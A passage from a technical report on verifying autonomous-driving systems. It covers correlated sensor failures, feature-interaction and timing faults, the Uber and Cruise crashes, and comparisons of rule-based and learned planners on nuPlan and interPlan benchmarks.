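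Engineers could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes about as much data as the direct test. Engineers need hundreds of millions of approaches to check, without further assumptions, that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million approaches. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argue that, at the failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

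Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Two networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on different images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. In the letter test, a penalty for shared errors could push the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

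Using different inputs lowered the correlation more, to an average of about 0.25 when five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that even their lowest correlations would reduce the necessary test data by at most a factor of ten.

These were small networks with error rates of about 10% to 30%, so the correlations may not carry over to road systems that fail once in 10,000 approaches. Gottschalk and colleagues also say their results don't apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar, which differ physically. The experiments are better evidence against assuming independence than for any particular correlation on the road.

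A more careful calculation treats the shared causes separately:

P(both miss) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two channels' miss rates in that condition. This is how the fog example gave 10⁻⁵. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the remaining errors of a camera and a lidar to be only weakly dependent once engineers have accounted for the atmosphere and the layout of the scene.

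The method works only if the conditions capture what makes an object hard for both channels to detect. Gottschalk and colleagues tried something similar by sorting images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Without the penalty for shared errors, the lowest correlation in any group was still 0.23. Those networks saw the same images, so the correlation might be lower between a camera and a radar.

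Engineers can avoid the assumption by running both channels on the same approaches and counting joint misses. But 3,000 approaches without a joint miss show only that the pair misses fewer than one object in 1,000, the same limit that 3,000 approaches without a miss would show for one channel alone.

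## Finding failures that arise between correct modules

The vehicle-level risk calculation leaves out crashes in which every module meets its own requirements, like the collision with the lorry on the wet road. Engineers have to test the connections between modules to find these failures. The table lists four kinds.

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commands | The car breaks a requirement that the responsible driving function meets when it runs alone | Run the same scenario with all the functions, then with only the responsible one |
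| Timing | The same recording produces different results in different runs | Replay the recording with varied start times and delays, and check which inputs each output used |
| Errors that grow downstream | Every module's error is within its limit, but the car takes a dangerous path | Replace one module's output with the true values and see whether the crash disappears |
| Wrong change of operating mode | Two modes are active at once, or none is, or the car keeps switching | Check every sequence of events in a model, then inject faults and recoveries into the real hardware |

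### Conflicting commands

A feature interaction occurs when one driving function affects the behaviour of another. For example, if a pedestrian steps out while cruise control is requesting acceleration, pedestrian protection requests braking, and an integration component has to choose between the two requests. Lane keeping and cruise control, the proven pair, avoided this conflict because they sent commands to different parts of the car.

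Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for such conflicts in two versions of a self-driving system from IEE, an industrial company in Luxembourg. Both versions combined cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. IEE's engineers had already written a different set of rules for each version to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

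The search varied the positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle in front and a pedestrian, along with the position of a traffic sign and the density of fog. It had a separate target for each combination of a branch in the integration code and one of five safety requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians. For each target, a simulated test received a score from 0 to 3:

- **Above 2:** the test did not reach the branch.
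- **Above 1, up to 2:** it reached the branch, but the integration component did not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one, such as 40% braking instead of 80%.
- **Above 0, up to 1:** the component did replace the command, but the car still met the requirement.
- **0:** the car violated the requirement.

The program repeatedly combined and altered the tests with the lowest scores. After 12 hours, it had found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. A search that ignored unsafe replacements found 2.1 and 2.8, and one that only tried to run every branch found 0.4 and 1.8. All three searches ran every branch of the integration code, so running every branch is poor evidence that the rules are safe.

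Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a failure only if the responsible function met the requirement when it ran alone in the same scenario. They showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they hadn't known about them, and identified ways to correct the rules. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults, though the engineers reviewed only four, and every scenario had only one vehicle ahead, one pedestrian and one sign.

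Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, went on to repair such rules automatically. A rule can have the wrong condition, such as activating pedestrian protection only when the pedestrian is already too close. Rules can also be in the wrong order. For example, a car may be travelling at 105 km/h near a 100 km/h sign, behind a vehicle travelling at 115 km/h. If the system checks the vehicle-following rule before the speed-limit rule, cruise control keeps accelerating and the speed-limit rule never takes effect. Swapping the two rules fixes this.

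The repair program ARIEL changes conditions and reorders rules, then reruns the simulated tests. It gives priority to the most severe failures and keeps partial repairs to build on. It repaired the faults in two industrial systems, taking an average of five hours for one and eleven for the other. The alternative repair methods succeeded in at most 12 of 20 runs, and some never succeeded. Engineers found ARIEL's changes understandable and said they couldn't have produced them from their own expertise alone. But a repair that passes the existing tests may create a new conflict elsewhere, so engineers should search the repaired rules for failures again.

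### Timing between components

Two deterministic modules can form a non-deterministic system if the timing or order of the messages between them varies. In *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in the Adaptive Platform, a software standard for cars from the industry consortium AUTOSAR. The platform is meant for functions that need a lot of computing power.

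In a small example, one program sends another instructions to set a number, add to it and report the result. The code can print any of four values, although it looks as if it should always print 3. This happens because the receiving program, by default, handles each instruction in a separate thread, and the threads can run in any order.

The consortium's demonstration software includes a brake assistant with the same weakness. A camera component sends an image about every 50 milliseconds, and later components find the lane, detect vehicles in it and decide whether to brake. Each component keeps its latest input in a one-item buffer, and a separate timer triggers it to read the buffer every 50 milliseconds.

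Suppose a component normally reads its buffer 1 millisecond after a new image arrives. If one image is 2 milliseconds late, the component finds the buffer empty and waits for its next turn. By then, the next image has overwritten the late one, so the system loses a whole image even though both components followed their code. The vehicle detector needs both an image and the lane position, so it can also combine an image with the lane position from a different image.

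Menard and colleagues ran the brake assistant on two small computers, processed 100,000 images and counted the lost and mismatched inputs. Across 20 such experiments, the error rate ranged from 0.018% to 22.25% and averaged 5.6%. The rate seemed to depend strongly on the offsets between the components' timers, which were set by when each component started. A test team could therefore measure almost no errors one day and lose more than a fifth of the inputs after a restart. Processing more images without restarting would probably not reveal the problem.

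Their remedy attaches a time tag to every message and makes the receiver wait before processing it. The earliest processing time is

t + D + L + E

where t is the tag, D is the deadline for the sender to finish its work, L is the longest time the network may take, and E is the largest possible difference between the two computers' clocks. If these limits hold, no message with an earlier tag can still be on its way, so the receiver can process messages in the order of their tags. The vehicle detector accepts an image and a lane position only if their tags match. If a message breaks one of the limits, the system reports an error instead of silently losing data.

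The drawback is a longer delay, because every component has to allow for the slowest case. Menard and colleagues set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds for the four components after the camera, and allowed 5 milliseconds for each message. With three messages between the four components, the brake decision can come up to 75 milliseconds after the image arrives. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, and the braking budget has to include that distance.

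The new version ran correctly and deterministically on the test computers, but its deadlines were estimates. Engineers would need to establish the longest computing times before relying on those deadlines in a car. They could also choose shorter deadlines and accept occasional errors, which the system would report.

Engineers can also monitor timing while the car drives. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for automated shuttle buses that includes monitors for the frequency and delay of messages. A frequency monitor can detect missing images, but not a lane position that arrives on schedule and belongs to the wrong image. Detecting that mismatch requires tags or a comparison of the data itself.

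### Errors that grow downstream

A small error in one module can cause a large error in a later one. Suppose perception reports a pedestrian's position every 0.1 seconds, with an error of up to 20 cm. If prediction calculates speed from two successive positions, their errors can combine to 40 cm, which makes the speed wrong by 4 metres per second. The position predicted for two seconds ahead could then be wrong by about 8 metres. Averaging over more reports reduces this error, but it also delays prediction's response when the pedestrian starts to run.

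In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often module errors cause the whole car to fail. They ran Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in a simulator. They selected 100 scenarios in which Pylot had driven normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. The table shows the share of runs that then failed, averaged over three repetitions.

| Module and size of the added errors | Small | Medium | Large |
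|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: outline of each object changed by up to 10%, 20% or 50% | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction: path points moved by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 m | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning: path points moved by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 m | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The 4% for medium perception errors is the average of the three published results, although Wang and colleagues give it as 6%.

In these scenarios, reducing prediction errors from half a metre to 10 cm would prevent most of the failures they cause, but reducing perception errors from 20% to 10% would make almost no difference. A 20% change in an object's outline isn't comparable with half a metre on a path, so these figures don't show that prediction matters more in general. Random errors partly cancel out over successive frames, so a constant error of the same size could be more dangerous.

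A module's score can improve without the car driving better, because the score may treat harmless and dangerous errors alike. Perception is commonly scored by how much an object's reported outline overlaps its real one. Shifting the outline half a metre out of the car's path can cause a collision, while shifting it half a metre into the path may cause an unnecessary stop, yet both errors can lower the score by the same amount. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Pylot was turning left and perception placed nearby vehicles too far to the left. Pylot treated the gap as safe, kept accelerating and crashed. A new perception module could have a smaller average error but make this error more often.

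MoDitector searches for collisions that one chosen module causes. It favours scenarios in which that module makes large errors and the others make small ones. In three-hour searches of each of four driving situations, it found an average of 217 such collisions in total, compared with 79 for the best existing method.

Wang and colleagues then reran each collision with the suspected module's output replaced. For perception and prediction, they substituted the true values, which prevented 89% of the collisions blamed on each module. In the rest, later modules still caused a crash after receiving correct data. Planning and control had no single correct path or command, so the team substituted immediate braking, which prevented all the collisions blamed on these modules. This is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that braking would have prevented the collisions, whatever had caused them.

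MoDitector also excludes many of the failures that arise between modules. It counts a collision only if exactly one module exceeds its error limit in the last half second. About two-thirds of the 363 collisions that two older search tools found in Pylot did not meet a similar one-module condition, usually because several modules had made errors. A collision in which every module stayed within its limit would not count either.

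Engineers can still use the replacement test on these collisions, one module at a time. If correct output from either perception or prediction would have prevented the crash, they can't attribute it to one module alone. They may need to tighten the limit on perception errors or make prediction less sensitive to them. They should also examine more than the last half second before the crash, because a tracking error can begin much earlier.

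### Wrong changes of operating mode

A car without an attentive driver has to be fail-operational, which means that when a part fails, it can keep driving safely for a while instead of switching itself off. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) checked how a BMW system switches to its backup.

The car has a normal channel and a backup channel, each with its own sensors, control software, brakes and power steering. It has one normal mode and three backup modes, which use different combinations of these parts. Seven small programs, called state machines, jointly select the mode. They run on separate control units and exchange messages about whether each unit is starting up, ready, active or passive. They have more than 6,000 possible combinations of states.

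The logic must activate a working backup within 200 milliseconds of a fault. It also must not react to a single lost message, so a unit declares a connection faulty only after several consecutive messages are lost. Because of these requirements, the exact order of events matters.

Suppose the backup channel stops receiving messages from the normal one and takes over. If the connection recovers at that moment, the normal channel may stay active because it has not yet registered a fault. Both channels would then send driving commands, even though each has followed its rules.

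Schmid and colleagues used model checking, in which a computer explores the sequences of events that a model allows and looks for any that break a rule. One rule was that two modes must never be active at once, and another was that the car must not switch back and forth between modes. The model had 69 variables and 38 rules, and each step represented a 10-millisecond processing cycle (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020, *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*).

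The checks covered 48 single faults and 2,256 pairs of faults. The pairs include both orders, because a steering fault followed by a power fault can require a different response from the same faults in reverse. The second fault could begin in any of the 20 cycles within 200 milliseconds, which gives about 45,000 cases. If it could also clear in any of 20 later cycles, there would be about 900,000. Checking the pairs took the computer seven days.

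Model checking found one case in which two modes became active at once, which required particular timing while a communication bus was recovering from a fault. Schmid and colleagues found no other unspecified behaviour. They call this failure theoretical but say other analyses would have missed failures like it. The usual method in the car industry lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure, but it can't cover billions of possible sequences.

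The result applies to the model, which is simpler than the car. In the model, all seven state machines calculate their next state in the same cycle, while real control units run on separate clocks. It also leaves out differences between types of communication bus. Schmid and colleagues argue that letting faults occur at any time makes up for much of this. But Fritzsch and colleagues warn that simplifying a system can hide real failures and create false ones, so engineers should repeat the riskiest sequences on the real control units, with faults that begin and clear at slightly different moments.

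### The Uber collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road with the street lights on, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 mph (about 18 metres per second), a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 29 metres to stop, so the car had plenty of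 time after the first detection.

One fault was in the perception module, which kept changing its classification of the woman. Smart Cities Dive reports that the labels alternated between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", although "pedestrian" conflicts with the NTSB's finding. It also reports that the system didn't predict she would cross because she was not at a crosswalk. Failing to account for this is a gap in the requirements for prediction, since people often cross outside crosswalks.

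The fault between modules was how tracking handled a new label. According to *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, the system reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it didn't recognise that the woman was moving into the car's path. Apollo failed similarly in the perception-error tests, when the software kept reporting a pedestrian as a new object. Engineers could have tested for this by feeding the system correct positions with changing labels. Because nobody can guarantee a perfect classifier, a safer contract would require tracking to keep an object's movement history when its label changes.

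The connection between the software and the person in the driver's seat was also faulty. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also off while Uber's software was driving. The car therefore depended on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but the system did not ensure that she was watching or had time to act. It alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

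The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, when the car was about 21 metres away. On the same braking assumptions, full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph but would not have prevented the collision. Preventing the collision required an earlier correct prediction. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

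Other faults were organisational. Fortune reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car to one less than five months earlier. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A second operator might have noticed the woman, though the tracking fault would have remained. Even if Uber had corrected the tracking, which could have prevented this crash, its only backup for the next software fault would have been a single inattentive person.

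### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what the car had done. Cruise published their findings in January 2024.

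The main fault inside a module was in collision detection, which wrongly classified the impact as a hit from the side. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian, who was now underneath it. The module that chose to pull over relied on the wrong classification. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane.

The car therefore wrongly switched operating mode, from stopped after a collision to pulling over. A safer contract would have required it to stay still and call for help until it had positive evidence that nobody was under or against it. Engineers could test this by giving the system a false report of a side impact while a dummy lies under the car. Testing only whether the car pulls over smoothly after a real side impact would not reveal the problem.

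The organisation's faults came mainly after the crash. Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but in meetings with regulators they relied on a video to show this and did not explain it clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and a hostile attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Regulators need to know about a second movement like this to judge whether the other cars running the same software should stay on the road, though better disclosure would not have prevented the injury.

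## Deciding which parts of driving need learned components

Engineers could have corrected the tracking fault in the Tempe crash with a written rule that keeps an object's movement history when its label changes. They couldn't have corrected the unstable labels this way, because nobody knows how to write a rule that recognises a woman pushing a bicycle at night.

Engineers therefore have to decide whether written rules are enough for each part of the system or it needs a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The table applies three questions to five parts of the driving task. An unprotected turn crosses oncoming traffic that isn't stopped by a red light.

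| Task | Can engineers write down the correct output? | Can they list the inputs that matter? | Does the right action depend on how others respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control | Yes, the requested deceleration within a set time | Yes, such as wheel speed, brake pressure and load | No |
| Lane keeping | Yes, a maximum distance from the lane centre | Yes, such as lane position, heading, speed and curvature | Hardly |
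| Pedestrian detection | Yes for a staged scene, but not as a rule about pixels | No | No |
| Unprotected turn | Partly, since several different gaps may be acceptable | Partly, since other drivers' intentions matter | Yes |
| Police officer's hand signals | Only for standard signals | No, since the meaning depends on the whole scene | Yes, since the officer reacts to the car |

Written rules suit brake control. A network might brake slightly more smoothly, but engineers would give up the proof that the controller behaves correctly. Written rules also suit lane keeping once the car knows where the lane is. Finding worn markings in a camera image is a perception task, so a single driving function can need both written rules and a learned component.

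Detecting pedestrians and recognizing hand signals both need learned components, though few recordings show a police officer directing traffic around a crash. In uncertain cases, a written rule can make the car stop and call for help. Unprotected turns are harder to classify because rules can handle them only with assumptions about what other drivers will do.

### Why perception resists written rules

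A requirement for pedestrian detection is easy to write. For example, the module might have to report the position of every person within 50 metres to within 20 cm. Engineers can check its output by having a surveyor measure the position of a dummy. But the module receives pixels, so somebody still has to work out how to determine from them where people are in the street.

A rule that looks for upright shapes between one and two metres tall moving at walking speed would miss a crouching child, a wheelchair user and the woman lying under the Cruise car. Widening the rule to include them also lets in dogs, bin bags and posters of people, and each correction creates new exceptions. The rule also has to cope with changes in lighting, because the same coat produces different pixels in sun, shade and headlights. Training a network on labelled images removes the need to write the rule by hand but,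 as explained earlier, doesn't supply the missing specification.

Perception needs learning mostly to identify objects and judge what they might do. The braking contract requires neither, only a report of any obstacle at least 50 cm high. Lidar measures shape directly, so a deterministic module can group laser returns that rise above the road and report an obstacle without identifying it. It can find a white trailer as easily as a red one, as long as the trailer reflects enough light. But it may also report spray or a drifting plastic bag, and it can't distinguish a statue from a person about to step off the kerb.

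### A merge that never happens

A planner receives a short list of objects instead of millions of pixels, so written rules can handle more of its task, but the number of rules still grows quickly. A rule against crossing the centre line needs an exception for a parked lorry, and that exception needs another rule to distinguish a parked lorry from one waiting at a red light. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, met this problem when scoring planners. They had to switch off the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane in scenarios where the car could pass an obstacle only by using that lane.

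Rules can also conflict, as the four driving functions in the IEE systems did. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 rules and 19,900 for 200. The two rules in most pairs never apply at the same time, but engineers have to find the pairs that do.

Traffic that requires negotiation adds a different problem. Suppose a car stopped at the end of a slip road has to join traffic moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with 45-metre gaps between vehicles. The car accelerates at 2 m/s², so it takes 7.5 seconds and 56 metres to reach the speed of the traffic. In that time, a vehicle that doesn't slow down covers 112 metres and gains 56 metres on the car. Even if the car, which is 5 metres long, pulls out directly behind a passing vehicle, it has only 40 metres behind it, so a planner that assumes nobody will slow down has to reject every gap.

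If the next driver brakes at b m/s², the car needs a space behind it of

15² / (2 × (2 + b))

If the approaching driver brakes gently (b = 1.5), the car needs 32 metres and can merge with 8 metres to spare. If the driver holds a constant speed (b = 0), the car needs 56 metres, which is more than the gap available. In the worst case, the driver accelerates as hard as the car does (b = −2). The formula then divides by zero, because the closing speed never falls and no gap is long enough. A planner that always assumes the worst case therefore stays on the slip road as long as any vehicle is approaching.

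Assuming that drivers will brake is also dangerous, because if the car pulls out and the next driver keeps going, that driver reaches it in about 3.5 seconds. Human drivers edge forward, watch whether the other driver slows, and then commit or wait. Engineers can write rules for this too, but they have to decide how much slowing counts as giving way, and a driver may be slowing for a bend instead.

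### What the planning benchmarks measure

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-written and learned planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The comparison used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the planner controlled the car and had to deal with the results of its own errors. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and safe distances, but causing a collision usually reduces a scenario's score to zero.

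One planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired distance. The exponent δ controls how quickly the acceleration fades near the target speed. This one line scored 77 in traffic that reacts to the car, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

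Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which applies the rule at five target speeds and three sideways positions. It simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds and chooses the best. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid, a planner that combines written rules with a learned component, won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. In the published version, the learned component changes only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. The learned component therefore improves the planner's score for predicting a human driver's path but doesn't affect how the car drives, so the good driving comes entirely from the written rules.

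The benchmark also suited those rules. PDM-Closed chooses paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. It receives a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, and it can't change lanes. The other vehicles also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them unrealistically passive.

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to test planners in rarer situations in the same simulator. Its 80 scenarios include construction zones, crashed cars, pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, and lane changes in light to heavy traffic. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, but the best learned planners in the test scored only 25. Almost every planner scored zero at the accident sites.

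Even the score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed drove. It averaged 62 in the lane-change scenarios but never reached the lane it needed, because it earned points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model with a rule for changing lanes reached the right lane in 52% of these scenarios but collided in 20%. Some collisions happened because the planner wrongly relied on vehicles behind it to brake.

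The best result, 53, came from a mixed planner in which a language model chose a manoeuvre once a second and PDM-Closed carried it out. This planner sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. Language models that planned the path themselves scored at most 22. These were models such as Llama-7B and GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

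### Rules, learning and mixtures since 2025

Most purely learned planners still score below PDM-Closed on nuPlan's ordinary driving, but one now scores higher. The table gives scores in reactive traffic from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026). "PDM + PPO" uses PDM-Closed for routine driving and switches to a learned planner when all 15 of PDM-Closed's paths score zero.

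| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | Not reported |
| PDM + PPO | Mixed | 92.5 | 43.2 |
| FlowDrive\* | Mixed | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Mixed | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW learned by trial and error, driving against copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated km in ten days. It is an exception among purely learned planners. *CarPLAN* (2026) reports a nuPlan score of 84.6 and *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 82.6, both well below PDM-Closed.

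Mosaic repeatedly chooses the better of two proposed paths, one from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive\*. Each planner alone scored zero at interPlan's accident sites, but together they scored 29.8. Mixing doesn't guarantee a good result, though. In the comparison in *FlowDrive* (2025), GameFormer, which the table groups with the rule-based and mixed planners, scored 79.8 on nuPlan but only 11.1 on interPlan.

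The nuPlan scenarios can no longer be used to rank the best planners. The 0.4-point gap between Mosaic and GIGAFLOW is equivalent to about four of the 1,118 scenarios going from zero to full marks. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions scored as Mosaic's fault and attributed 12 to the benchmark itself. In five of those 12, the car started the scenario already in a collision or about to have an unavoidable one.

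Distelzweig and colleagues made a harder test from Waymo's recordings, with 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 in which the car has to interact closely with others. The table shows the scores when the other drivers were a mix of aggressive, normal and cautious.

| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61.1 | 24.6 |
| PPO (learned) | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| PDM + PPO (mixed) | 68.5 | 56.7 |

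The rules do slightly better in routine traffic and much worse when the car has to negotiate. In the interactive scenes, PDM-Closed scored 34.0 among aggressive drivers but only 16.5 among cautious ones. Cautious drivers give way and end up blocking a car whose planner can't negotiate, as in the merge problem, because both sides wait.

The learned planner had trained against copies of itself and almost never hit them, but it collided about ten times as often with vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The test leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements regardless of what the car does.

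The choice of simulated traffic can favour one kind of planner. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based vehicles with learned ones and reported that this showed the advantages of learned planners more clearly.

All these planners received the true positions of other road users. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports a test closer to what a modular car would face. The test kept the learned perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model, and replaced only the planner, using sixteen textbook designs in turn. Nine drove better than UniAD's own planner and seven drove worse. The best one first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the car's speed and position to avoid moving ones. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD.

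In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the best textbook planner 13 times. But the textbook planner had no advantage when another car swerved towards the self-driving car, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the swerve. Overall, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these using the same perception, so better planning could have prevented those crashes. Both planners hit a car in another 131 of the 182, and Look's results don't show whether perception or planning was to blame.

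This is good evidence that written planning can work with learned perception, but not that it works best. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator adds only cars, not pedestrians, and it doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes obstacles easier to pass.

### The case for training everything together

Supporters of end-to-end training criticize the object list as well as written planning rules. Suppose two pedestrians stand at the kerb, one looking at a phone and the other waving the car past. If the list contains only type, position and speed, it omits this difference, and no planner that relies on the list can respond to it. Engineers could add a field for gestures, but they can't add fields for things they haven't thought of.

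The other objection is that tuning modules separately doesn't optimise the driving as a whole. *Is End-to-end the Endgame for Level 4 Autonomy?*, an Edge AI and Vision Alliance article by an analyst whose firm sells market reports on the subject, notes that each module has its own objective and the system has no overall one.

A detection threshold shows how much this can matter. Suppose perception estimates the probability p that an object is real. To make the fewest mistakes, the module should report the object when p is above 50%. But in the earlier example of harm limits, a missed stop was 500 times as likely as a false one to injure someone severely. To minimise severe injuries, the module should report the object when

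500p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above about 0.2%. Joint training could find this threshold by letting the cost of bad driving change the perception stage. Engineers can also calculate it, as here, if they know the costs. Such a low threshold would cause many false stops, however, so it would be better to pass p to the planner and let the car slow down a little for doubtful objects. That requires a wider interface, which supports the objection to narrow ones.

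However, joint training improves only what the training process measures, which is often how closely the planned path matches a human driver's. Dauner and colleagues found that this match is a poor predictor of how well a planner drives. A small network of theirs scored 86 for predicting the human path but only 54 when it drove in reactive traffic, because its small errors accumulated and could take the car off the road. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 for prediction and 77 for driving. Training in a simulator where the car's errors affect what happens next, as GIGAFLOW did, avoids this problem but depends on realistic traffic.

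### Do intermediate meanings reduce the data needed?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that a system divided into meaningful parts can need far fewer training examples than one trained end to end. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells systems divided this way.

As the 3/r rule implies, showing that a system fails on less than a share ε of inputs takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training an end-to-end system to take several orders of magnitude more. But some failures require several things to go wrong together. If the car hits another vehicle only when that vehicle is in a dangerous position and detection misses it, then

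P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss | dangerous position)

Engineers assume that the system detects vehicles in dangerous positions at least as well as vehicles in general, because dangerous vehicles are close and unusual ones are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. They can then estimate the miss rate from all the vehicles the camera sees.

More generally, suppose T events must all happen for the car to fail, and the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as it is on its own. Then

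P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the earlier 3/r rule, extended to three limits at once, about 4 million examples without a failure would establish each of the three probabilities. Testing the whole system directly would take more than 10¹⁸ examples.

The result depends heavily on c. Suppose trailers standing across the road are one in 10,000 of the vehicles the camera sees but one in 100 of those dangerously close ahead. If detection misses half of these trailers and nothing else, its miss rate is 100 times higher among the close vehicles than among all vehicles, so c is 100. A shared cause can raise the failure rate even more. If one condition makes all three events happen together once in a billion cases, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁹, about 750 million times the calculated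 limit. Engineers would need data on joint failures to rule this out, the same difficulty Gottschalk and colleagues found with redundant sensors.

The argument makes a second assumption when it moves from the modules to the whole car. If all the modules work at least half the time,

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the module failure probabilities) + P(system fails | every module works)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. The term also covers the car that hit the lorry on the wet road even though every module met its guarantee, and the brake assistant that combined mismatched images. Measuring this term by testing alone takes on the order of 1/ε examples of the whole system, so the large saving remains only if engineers can rule out such failures by analysis.

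Despite the paper's title, the proof is also mostly about testing rather than training. Much of the saving comes from requiring several failures at once, and a car with two separate end-to-end networks could get some of it too.

More recent theory covers training itself, though for models that solve problems in a sequence of steps, not for driving. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps if the training data show every intermediate result. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes problems where a learner given only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to the number of steps. If both results held for a five-stage driving system, intermediate labels would reduce the data needed by a factor of about five, which is useful but far from exponential.

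Intermediate labels can be wasted effort. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which each step is hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so learning the answer takes no examples. Something similar happens when developers pay people to label whether a vehicle is a lorry or a bus, although the car would stop for either.

### What developers report

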